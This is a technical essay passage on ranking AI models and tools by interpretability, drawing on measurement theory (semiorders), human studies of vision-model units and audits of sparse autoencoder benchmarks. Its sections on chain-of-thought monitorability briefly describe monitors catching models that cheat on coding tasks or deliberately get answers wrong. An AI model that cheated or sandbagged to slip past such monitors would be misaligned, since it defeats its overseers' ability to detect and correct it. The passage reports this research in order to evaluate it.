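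Counting fails for infinite sets, because the counts may be infinite. If the objects can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, Suppes and Zinnes prove that a score still exists, by numbering the objects one at a time much as Rizza does. For larger sets, the two axioms do not guarantee a score. Their counterexample ranks pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. A score would have to leave a gap between (x, 0) and (x, 1) for every real number x. These gaps would not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, but there are more real numbers than rational ones, so no such score exists. A score exists only if the set also has a countable subset that is order-dense, which means roughly that any two objects outside the subset have a member of it between them. This problem does not arise for real models, because a model on a computer is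 a finite string of digits, so even the set of all possible models can be listed.

If inspectors give every model a success rate and rank the models by it, the ranking automatically satisfies the axioms, because the order of numbers is complete and transitive. The axioms could fail when inspectors compare models directly, or when they have to combine results from several tasks, tools or groups of readers into one verdict.

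### When tasks disagree

Suppose inspectors test three models on three tasks, with these success rates:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's next answer | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Find a planted fault | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Explain why the model refused a request | 80% | 70% | 90% |

One way to compare models is to call one more interpretable than another if it does better on most tasks. This comparison is not always transitive, even when every pair has a clear winner. With three models and three tasks, A can beat B on the first and third tasks, B can beat C on the first two, and C can beat A on the last two. A score f that matched these results would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible.

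A regulator who used this rule could make any of the three models win by choosing the order of comparisons. If A is compared with B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B is compared with C first, B wins and then loses to A. Averaging the scores would produce a three-way tie, but it assumes that ten points on one task are worth ten points on another. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that majority voting is not the only rule with problems.

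Ranking one model above another only if it does better on every task rules out cycles, but it leaves all three of these pairs unranked, because each model does worse than each of the others on some task.

Data on real models show a milder version of this. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored the chain of thought of five language models, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Legibility is high if a person can follow the text, and coverage is high if the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each chain of thought 0 to 4 points on both. The tests used only hard problems that the models had solved, since on easy ones the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The averages, as percentages of full marks,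 were:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 | 99.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 | 97.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71 | 96.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 | 98.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33 | 95.27 |

If a model must do at least as well as another on both scores to rank above it, seven of the ten pairs can be ordered. The exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. When Emmons and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, Flash beat DeepSeek-R1 on both scores, so that pair could be ordered too. The coverage gap that had prevented this was only a quarter of a point, and Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences between models negligible. The table is therefore more useful for illustrating the rule than as evidence about these five models.

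### Several functions for one order

A partial order is a transitive comparison that may leave some pairs unranked. Because any two numbers can be compared, a single function cannot represent an order that leaves pairs unranked, but several functions together can. In the example, a ≽ b exactly when a scores at least as high as b on both legibility and coverage.

This is always possible for a finite set of models, provided that the comparison is transitive and each model counts as at least as interpretable as itself. For each model x in the set, let f_x(a) = 1 if a ≽ x and 0 otherwise. If a ≽ b, transitivity ensures that a gets a 1 wherever b does, so a scores at least as high as b on every function. If a ≽ b is false, then f_b(b) = 1 and f_b(a) = 0, so a scores lower than b on that function. This construction uses one function per model, but fewer are often enough, and two are enough for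 the five language models.

The legibility and coverage scores can each be transformed by a different strictly increasing function without changing the order of the models on either score. We therefore cannot use the scores to determine whether Flash's 0.13-point lead over Pro in legibility makes up for its 1.49-point deficit in coverage. A regulator who publishes both scores can still identify the models that no other model beats on both, here Pro and Flash.

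Turning a partial order into a single score produces rankings that the evidence does not support. The counting rule gives Pro 4, Flash 3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 2 each, and Qwen3 1. These scores respect all seven ranked pairs, but they also put Pro above Flash, a pair the evidence does not rank. With the other rater's scores, Pro and Flash tie at 4. Flash gains a point only because it now ranks above DeepSeek-R1, which has no bearing on how Flash compares with Pro.

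### Nine vision models and 130,000 responses

Experiments can test whether people understand some networks better than others. In the classic one, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine networks that recognise what is in a photograph. The oldest, GoogLeNet, was almost ten years old and had 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. Others differed in architecture, in the number of images they had learned from (one million or 400 million), or in whether training had made them robust to small malicious changes in an image.

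The experiment measured how well people understand single units, mostly channels that respond to some visual feature. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units at random from each network, 767 in all. For each unit, a participant saw one group of nine images that activate it strongly and another group of nine that activate it least, along with two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant had to pick the new photograph that activates the unit strongly. For example, someone who has worked out that the unit responds to feathers will pick a photograph of a bird. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

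The explanatory images were either photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as much as possible. More than 1,900 people took part through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones to catch inattentive participants. About 30 people saw each unit. Of the 133,310 responses collected, the main analysis used the 76,000 that passed all the quality checks.

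With photographs as explanations, all nine models scored around 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. Having more weights or more training images did not raise the score, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy at classifying images varied much more than their interpretability scores, from about 60% to 85%.

Without significant differences, there is little evidence for an order, but the models are not necessarily equal. In a pilot with lab members, two models differed by 10 percentage points, which Zimmermann and colleagues considered large enough to matter in practice. They chose the number of units so that they would probably detect a difference of that size. Large gaps between most of these models are therefore unlikely on this task, but the study could easily have missed gaps of two or three points.

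The 80% also depended on an easy task, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with less extreme photographs. Even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, performance dropped sharply with photographs as explanations, and almost to guessing with synthetic images. It dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to understand in the original test did not reliably stay easy. Participants had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but this told them much less about its ordinary behaviour.

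The two explanation methods also gave partly different results. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. With synthetic images, the robust network did significantly better than every other model except GoogLeNet, whereas few models could be told apart with photographs. In a few models, people tended to understand the same units well with both methods, but this did not hold in general. A ranking based on synthetic images could therefore put the robust network near the top because of an advantage that disappears when inspectors use photographs, the more helpful method.

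### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000, which makes a ranking of hundreds of models unaffordable. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs, the program computes

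Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images.

The photograph that activates the unit strongly should have the higher Δ. An S-shaped function turns the difference between the two values into a probability of choosing correctly. The *machine interpretability score* is the average of this probability over 20 versions of the task. Only the steepness of the function had to be fitted to human answers, and 5% of the units from the earlier experiment were enough.

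Across models, the correlation between the scores and people's scores was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure covers 14 conditions across nine models, because people had seen two of the models in several settings, and differences between the settings may account for some of the agreement. For single units, the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 or so that a perfect predictor would have reached with only about 30 human answers per unit.

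Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that nobody had tried before. They used it to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks, then ran the experiment on 236 new people. Participants did best on the units picked as easy and worst on those picked as hard. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in old data, because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the results.

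They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Most models scored nearly the same, and the clearest differences were at the top and bottom of the ranking. Low-ranking models scored lower mainly because they had a group of nearly uninterpretable units, while the best units were about equally interpretable in all the models. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

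Averaging a score over units captures only a narrow notion of interpretability. After a single pass through its training images, one network scored around 0.93, higher than any of the 835 finished models, and its score declined for the rest of training. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A safety rule based on this score would favour a model that has barely learned anything. The score also applies to one explanation method at a time, and the 835 models were ranked using only photographs as explanations.

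### Comparisons of language models

Comparisons of language models from 2025 and 2026 report larger differences, but each measures interpretability differently. *LatentLens* (2026) presents a tool that describes *visual tokens* in words. These tokens are the pieces into which a model that handles both text and images divides a picture. On average, 86% of them were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, 78% in the larger Molmo-72B, between 55% and 62% in two other small models, and only 33% to 35% in two models with over 30 billion weights. Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance. But the paper links the Molmo models' lead to how closely they resemble the models in its main experiments, so the gap may partly reflect how well the tool suits each model.

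In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 language models, some ordinary ("dense") and others *mixtures of experts*, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks. For each of 58 concepts from grammar, code, mathematical typesetting and ordinary prose, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect the concept from one neuron, then from two, four and so on up to 64. If one neuron is enough, the model has something like a dedicated neuron for that concept. In matched pairs of models, the mixture of experts did better on nearly every concept, and its advantage was largest when the classifier used a single neuron. A mixture of experts from the OLMo family also beat a dense OLMo model that uses seven times as many weights on each piece of text.

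The agreement across concepts makes this stronger evidence than a difference in averages. However, Herbst and colleagues took the best layer for each concept and, in the mixtures of experts, the best expert as well. The mixtures might score higher partly because they offer many more places to look. A dedicated neuron also makes a concept easy to find, but finding it is only one part of understanding what a model does with it.

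The vision experiments suggest that larger models are no easier to understand. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report the opposite for models that their company, Guide Labs, trained to pass information through a layer of named concepts. As they increased training compute a thousandfold, four measures improved: how accurately the model recognised concepts, how cleanly it separated named concepts from the rest, how much of each prediction went through the concepts, and how well the concepts matched their labels. Because all four improved, the larger models rank above the smaller ones however the measures are weighted. The two results are compatible, since the vision researchers had concluded that designers would have to aim for interpretability explicitly. But the four measures depend on the concept layer, so they can't be used to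 rank these models against ordinary language models.

OpenAI has compared models by how well a second language model, the monitor, can predict some property of their behaviour, such as whether they cheated on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, and random guessing scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be unfair because models misbehave at different rates. When each model reasoned for as long as its settings allowed, OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists those others as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. The monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, which may be better at reading the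 reasoning of related models.

A ranking based on these results also ranks models at particular settings. Scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning, so a small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a large one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. A developer can therefore change a product's place in the ranking by changing how long the model reasons, without changing its weights.

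Guan and colleagues drop a test from a comparison if any model in it shows too little of the behaviour being tested. They warn that totals from different comparisons may therefore not match. Adding a third model could reverse the order of the first two by changing which tests count. Three separate two-way comparisons, each fair in itself, could even rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Rankings of tools are no more settled. Researchers often compare sparse autoencoders by having language models explain the features and score the explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on four such metrics. Two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one metric and by 0.01 on another, and the direction of the differences varied by metric. Single features were even harder to rank. On three of the four metrics, the ten best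 features from one random sample of text overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

### Ties that do not carry over

With noise like this, inspectors may reasonably ignore small differences. Suppose models A, B and C score 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and the smallest difference that counts is 0.03. A ties with B and B ties with C, because each pair is 0.02 apart, but C beats A by 0.04. This is not a weak order, because in a weak order two models that both tie with a third must tie with each other. However, the comparisons contain no cycle, and nothing is wrong with the scores.

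The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced the *semiorder* in 1956 to describe such comparisons. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate it with loudness: a listener may hear no difference between a first tone and a second, or between the second and a third, and still hear clearly that the first is louder than the third. They call the smallest difference that counts the just-noticeable difference. Writing a ≻ b for "a is definitely more interpretable than b", the axioms in the version by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes are:

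1. No model is definitely more interpretable than itself.
2. If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
3. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for every other model d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

The third axiom is easiest to see on a line. If a is more than one just-noticeable difference above b, and b is more than one above c, then a and c are more than two apart, so no model can be within one of both. For the second axiom, suppose a is more than one above b, and c is more than one above d. If a is at least as high as c, then a is also more than one above d. If c is higher than a, then c is also more than one above b.

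Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that any finite semiorder has a function f and a positive constant δ such that

a ≻ b exactly when f(a) > f(b) + δ.

In Luce's own version, the just-noticeable difference could vary from object to object, but the theorem shows that a constant one is always enough. Suppes and Zinnes saw no simple answer to how far the numbers can change. Some increasing transformations change which model beats which. For example, lowering A from 0.78 to 0.70 keeps the order of the three scores, but B would now beat A.

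In a semiorder, comparisons with a third model can reveal the order of two models that inspectors cannot tell apart directly. Suppose inspectors know only that C beats A and that B ties with both. They can still place B between A and C. B ranks above A because C beats A but not B, and C ranks above B because C beats A and B does not.

Results from experiments like the one on nine vision models can behave the same way. Model A may not differ significantly from model B, nor B from C, even though A and C clearly differ. Sorting models into groups of equals by linking such pairs is therefore unsafe.

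The just-noticeable difference can be a threshold for statistical significance or for practical importance, and only the first shrinks as data accumulate. With 70 million units, even tiny differences between types of layer became significant. If inspectors applied the 10-point difference from the pilot to the 835 vision models, whose averages span only about 0.11, two models would tie unless one scored below about 0.81 and the other above about 0.90. That threshold was a judgement about human scores, so it fits the machine scores only roughly, but ranking the models from 1 to 835 would clearly imply far more order than there is.

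Noise can also create an apparent difference that a fixed threshold would not catch. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test of whether a monitor notices a model getting answers wrong on purpose. Late in training, the model rarely did this, and many of the cases left in the test were ordinary mistakes that looked deliberate by chance. The score appeared to fall at that stage because these mistakes involved no intention for the monitor to find. With a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained to report a score for that stage.

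Two models can be unranked because they are too close to separate or because different tasks rank them differently, and the two cases need different remedies. Suppose A beats B and B beats C on each of two tasks, while D is the best of the four on one task and the worst on the other. D is then unranked against both A and C. This violates the third semiorder axiom, so no single score with a constant threshold can produce the pattern. If two models are close, a larger experiment may separate them or show that the difference is too small to matter. More data will not rank D against A, because D is easier to understand for one purpose and harder for the other, so someone has to decide which task matters more.

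## What current metrics compute and how well they hold up

Most current interpretability scores rate a tool for inspecting models, and the model itself only indirectly. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each token (a word or part of a word), it turns the list of numbers that one layer of a language model computes into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature, which *fires* when the entry is above zero. To rebuild the original list, the SAE adds up one fixed direction for each feature that fires. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. These SAEs turned 2,304 numbers into 32,768, with about 50 or 100 features firing per token.

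Training rewards a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for accurately reconstructing a model's activations from few features. It doesn't measure whether people can understand those features, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with. Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, many of which are collected in SAEBench, a standard test suite.

### Scoring descriptions of features

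Automated interpretation uses two language models in place of a human reader. SAEBench picks 1,000 of an SAE's features at random and collects the texts that activate each one most strongly. One language model, the explainer, describes what each feature's texts have in common, such as "names of rivers". A second, the scorer, uses that description to predict which of a set of new texts activate the feature. The score is how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity, averaged over the features.

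Van der Ben and colleagues study four of the several versions of the last step. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and its real activity. In *detection*, the scorer sorts whole passages by whether they make the feature fire. In *fuzzing*, the scorer judges whether the feature fires on the highlighted tokens in a passage. In *purity*, the scorer grades how well each passage fits the description, and the score is high if the feature fires most strongly on the passages that fit.

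The score for a single feature measures the quality of one explanation. The average over 1,000 features measures the combined performance of the SAE, the explainer and the scorer. A low average might therefore come from features without a clear meaning, an explainer that missed the meaning, or a scorer that misapplied a good description.

Two different descriptions can also earn the same high score. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that fires on these texts could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model guesses a person's gender from their profession, but both descriptions would score equally well on similar texts. Telling them apart would require testing the neuron on texts about women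 doctors or men in other jobs. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations can serve to evaluate models only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current ones fall short.

### Probing and removing features

*Sparse probing* tests SAE features in much the same way that Herbst and colleagues tested neurons. A program takes texts that people have labelled, for example as French or not French, and finds the few features that best separate the two groups. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those features alone, and the score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench's original version of the test uses five datasets. A later version, *sae-probes*, uses 113 and tunes each probe more carefully.

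Other tests remove features and measure the effect. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training texts describe, say, only male doctors and women in other jobs, so it can pick out the doctors by gender alone. The test then sets the ten features most associated with gender to zero and measures the probe's accuracy on balanced texts. The bias lowers accuracy on these texts, and the score is the fraction of that loss that removing the features recovers. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 90%, and the biased probe without those features 75%, the score is 0.5.

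*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each of four professions, then removes the features that matter most to one probe. The score is the accuracy that probe loses minus the average accuracy the other three lose. If the probe for nurses loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

*RAVEL* tests whether editing a few features can change a model's answer about one attribute of an entity without changing its answers about others. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer about a city's country should not change its answer about the local language. The *cause* score measures how well the edit changes the target answer, and the *isolation* score measures how well it preserves the other answers. The *disentanglement* score is the average of the two.

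These metrics all rate an SAE on one layer of one model, and only for the concepts in the test data. An SAE that separates gender from profession may still mix up the concepts a safety inspector cares about.

### Scoring circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for finding *circuits*, which are the parts of a network, and the connections between them, that do most of the work in a task. One task is to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives an apple to somebody. To test a proposed circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave it alone and give every other part of the network the values it would have had on an altered input, such as one with different names. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

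f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer that fits the altered input, and "nothing" means every part has its altered value. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything altered, and 2 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A circuit with the same m as the whole model scores 1.

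A larger circuit can be more faithful just because it leaves less out, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarize the results with two metrics. The *performance ratio* is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The two metrics differ when a circuit leaves out parts that hurt performance. A faithfulness of 1.2, for example, raises the performance ratio but also increases the distance, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

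A single faithfulness value rates one explanation of one behaviour. Mueller and colleagues designed the combined figures to rate methods for finding circuits. These figures do separate good methods from guessing. Random circuits had distances between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method for each model and task had a distance between 0.00 and 0.18. It is less certain that a low distance means a method has found the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues also tested methods on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit. The method with the best distance on the apple task in GPT-2, a small and much-studied OpenAI model, scored 0.28 at recovering the known circuit, where 1 is perfect, while random choice scored 0.44. They suggest that this slow method may have done poorly because it had fewer examples to work with.

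MIB also tests whether researchers can find where a model stores an intermediate step. A person adding 17 + 25 carries a one, but doesn't need to for 30 + 47. If certain features hold the carried digit, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons at such tests. On a set of school science questions, for example, averaged over layers, edits to selected neurons in Gemma-2 had the predicted effect 82% of the time, compared with 70% for edits to SAE features.

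### One SAE, five measurements

If a metric gives different scores when it measures the same thing twice, it can rank things only roughly. In an audit of SAEBench published in May 2026, Chanin ran each metric five times on one SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection, changing only the random seed. The seed affects choices such as which features the test samples. In the table, noise is the standard deviation of the five scores as a percentage of their average.

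| Metric | Average score | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
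| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If a single score has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 × *s*. With plenty of data, multiplying this by 1.96 would limit false alarms to one in twenty. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so the multiplier rises to 2.78, and the smallest reliable difference is about 3.93 × *s*. For sae-probes with five features, *s* is 0.002, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.008, and a gap of 0.005 would be no reason to prefer either SAE. Averaging several runs of each SAE would lower the threshold.

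These differences work like the just-noticeable difference in a semiorder. On most of the metrics, they are small enough to give a useful order with ties. The exception is TPP, where the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score with 50 features removed. At TPP's standard setting of ten features, the noise is 39%.

RAVEL's steadiness is partly misleading. Its cause and isolation scores each varied by nearly 0.02 between runs, but their average varied by only 0.001, so one must have risen almost exactly as much as the other fell. A single run therefore gives a reliable average, but it is a much less reliable way to judge whether an SAE is better at changing the target or at leaving the rest unchanged.

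### Telling SAEs apart

Chanin then tested whether the metrics improve as an SAE trains, since a nearly untrained SAE should not outscore a fully trained one. Chanin tracked four SAEs, covering two designs and two sparsity levels, as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The probing metrics, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement all rose. TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting. A researcher who relied on TPP or SCR would stop training early, and Chanin advises against using either metric.

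Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, propose a training method that discourages SAEs from splitting one concept between several features. They report better SCR and TPP scores than three rival methods and take this as a sign that their improved features help in practical tasks. The audit removes much of the support that these scores were supposed to add, though their main results rest on other measures, some of them repeated over five training runs.

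The four SAEs in this comparison were deliberately very different. Researchers more often compare small variations on one design, so Chanin also trained four variants three times each, changing only one setting between variants. The audit split the variation in each metric into differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and fluctuations during a run. A metric passed if differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation, a share that noise alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries.

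Only seven of 34 metrics passed. Four of them are what Chanin calls reconstruction metrics, which mostly measure how accurately an SAE rebuilds its input and don't show whether anyone understands the features. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL disentanglement. On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant came first in each of the three rounds of training. Chanin notes that this count could easily arise by chance, but a researcher who trained each variant once would be relying on the result of just one round.

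Different metrics also rank the same SAEs differently. The average correlation between Chanin's rankings from different metrics was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Each figure comes from only four SAEs, so neither is precise. In all three rounds, the four reconstruction metrics ranked one variant first and sae-probes with five features ranked another first, even though all of these metrics passed the test. More training runs would not settle this disagreement, because each metric already gives consistent results.

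### A test with known features

A metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial data in which the true features are known. Each activation is the sum of a few of 16,384 fixed directions, which are the true features. Some features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can fire only if its parent does, as "poodle" might require "dog". Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so none could capture all the true ones.

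Two metrics measure how good such an SAE is. One matches each SAE feature to a true feature and measures how closely their directions agree. The other measures whether each SAE feature fires at the same times as the true feature it resembles most. Chanin also built a perfect SAE that gets the maximum score on both.

Sparse probing did reasonably well. With 16 features per probe, its rank correlation with the agreement of directions was 0.49 when the target was a single true feature and 0.87 when it was a combination of two or three. But it could not separate the better SAEs on the easier, single-feature task, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 even though the agreement of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

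At their standard settings, TPP had almost no correlation with the agreement of directions (−0.03), and SCR had a correlation of 0.65. But SCR scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of ten, SCR's correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Its correlation at the standard setting also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often, or how variably, the true features fired.

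Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so nobody can test them this way. The favourable result for sparse probing comes from artificial data that may differ from a real model's activity.

The two standards of SAE quality, whether the learned directions match the true features and whether features fire at the right times, do not always agree. As more features fire at once, the directions tend to match as well or better, but for most designs the timing gets worse. Scores on sparse probing for single features correlated positively with direction accuracy (0.49) and negatively with timing accuracy (−0.22). Ranking these SAEs therefore requires deciding which kind of accuracy matters, even when all the true features are known.

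### Points that random features earn

Ranking requires only the order of the scores, but it helps to know what a useless SAE would score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs in which either the features' directions or their firing patterns were restricted to random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and were slightly ahead, at 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The 0.03 gap in interpretability may be real, since Chanin's smallest reliable difference for automated interpretation was about half that on another SAE. Even if it is, full training raises the score only slightly over leaving part of the features random.

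Chanin's own controls did worse, perhaps because their weights were random throughout. A random SAE with the usual number of features firing scored 0.694 on automated interpretation and 0.745 on sae-probes, while the real SAE scored 0.790 and 0.881. Both metrics rank the real SAE higher, but Chanin warns that someone who saw only the 0.745 might mistake a random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

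Another control shuffled the directions the SAE uses to rebuild its input, so that each feature was paired with an irrelevant one. Scores for automated interpretation and both kinds of probing stayed the same, within noise, because these metrics depend only on when features fire. RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An inspector therefore can't use the first three metrics to predict whether editing a model through its SAE features will work.

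Some of an explanation's score comes from how researchers build the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored data from fuzzing tests and found that a simple rule that ignores the explanation beat the language models used as scorers on every dataset measured. Another rule, which used only the order of the text, beat GPT-4's published simulation scores. The clues these rules rely on differ between pipelines, and one scorer's scores were higher on data that contained them. The paper does not show that the clues change how features rank against each other, so they may distort only comparisons between pipelines. It recommends publishing, next to every score, the best result achieved without using the explanation.

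*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) reports similar checks on SAEs for vision models. One common metric, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random numbers. Another, which measures whether similar images stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained one.

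Two new metrics based on people's labels passed. The first matches SAE features to attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly, and measures how well they coincide. For the second, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in a picture and checked whether the matched features responded. The second metric's score dropped to nearly zero for untrained and random SAEs.

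The two metrics disagreed even though both passed the same check. For one SAE design on bird photographs, larger SAEs matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to edited pictures peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The matching score also favours larger SAEs simply because more features give more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, which can change how SAEs of different sizes rank.

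### Choices in the pipeline

Automated interpretation requires choosing a source of test texts, a random draw of examples, an explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together accounted for more variation in scores than SAE design did, for all four scoring methods and both language models they tested. For simulation on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and SAE design for less than 7%. SAE design had its largest share, 11%, for detection on the larger Apertus-8B, where the source of the texts accounted for 50%.

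They also measured how consistent each feature's score stays when one of these choices changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Detection was the most stable metric overall. It reached 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other when only the wording of the descriptions changed, but dropped to 0.18 and 0.07 when new examples were drawn. Fuzzing was poor even when only the wording changed, at 0.24 and 0.27.

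Some of this instability is legitimate, since a feature for computer code may deserve a lower score on Wikipedia than on a collection that includes code. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weak. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem outside scoring. Researchers used chat data to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

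These findings are compatible with Chanin's noise of 0.5% for automated interpretation, because Chanin measured the average over 1,000 features, which can stay the same while individual features change rank. Average detection scores on Pythia were also fairly steady, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. Automated interpretation is therefore better suited to rating a whole SAE than to deciding whether people understand one particular feature, which is what an inspector looking for a deception feature would need. Chanin also kept the text source, explainer and scorer the same. The threshold of 0.016 should not be used to compare two papers that made different choices, since the text source alone moved the Pythia average by twice that much.

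The choice of scorer seems to matter less. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the scorer, then repeated the work with the larger GPT-5, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.81 and 0.94 for each type of SAE. In a user study, GPT-5-mini's answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is the more cautious figure, because two judges can match often if most of the answers are the same. These are good results for a replacement for human scorers, but they don't show how much scores depend on which examples are drawn. Two judges would also agree if both followed the same misleading clue in the test data.

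### When metrics disagree

When metrics conflict, a standard that doesn't depend on knowing the true features would help. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, try to derive one from a theorem about *polysemanticity*, the degree to which features mix several concepts. The theorem applies to SAEs with limits on how many features they use at once and how much error they make in reconstructing their input. Loosening either limit can never raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity, because every SAE that meets the tighter limits also meets the looser ones. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that a good metric should tend to rate an SAE as less polysemantic if it uses more features and makes larger errors.

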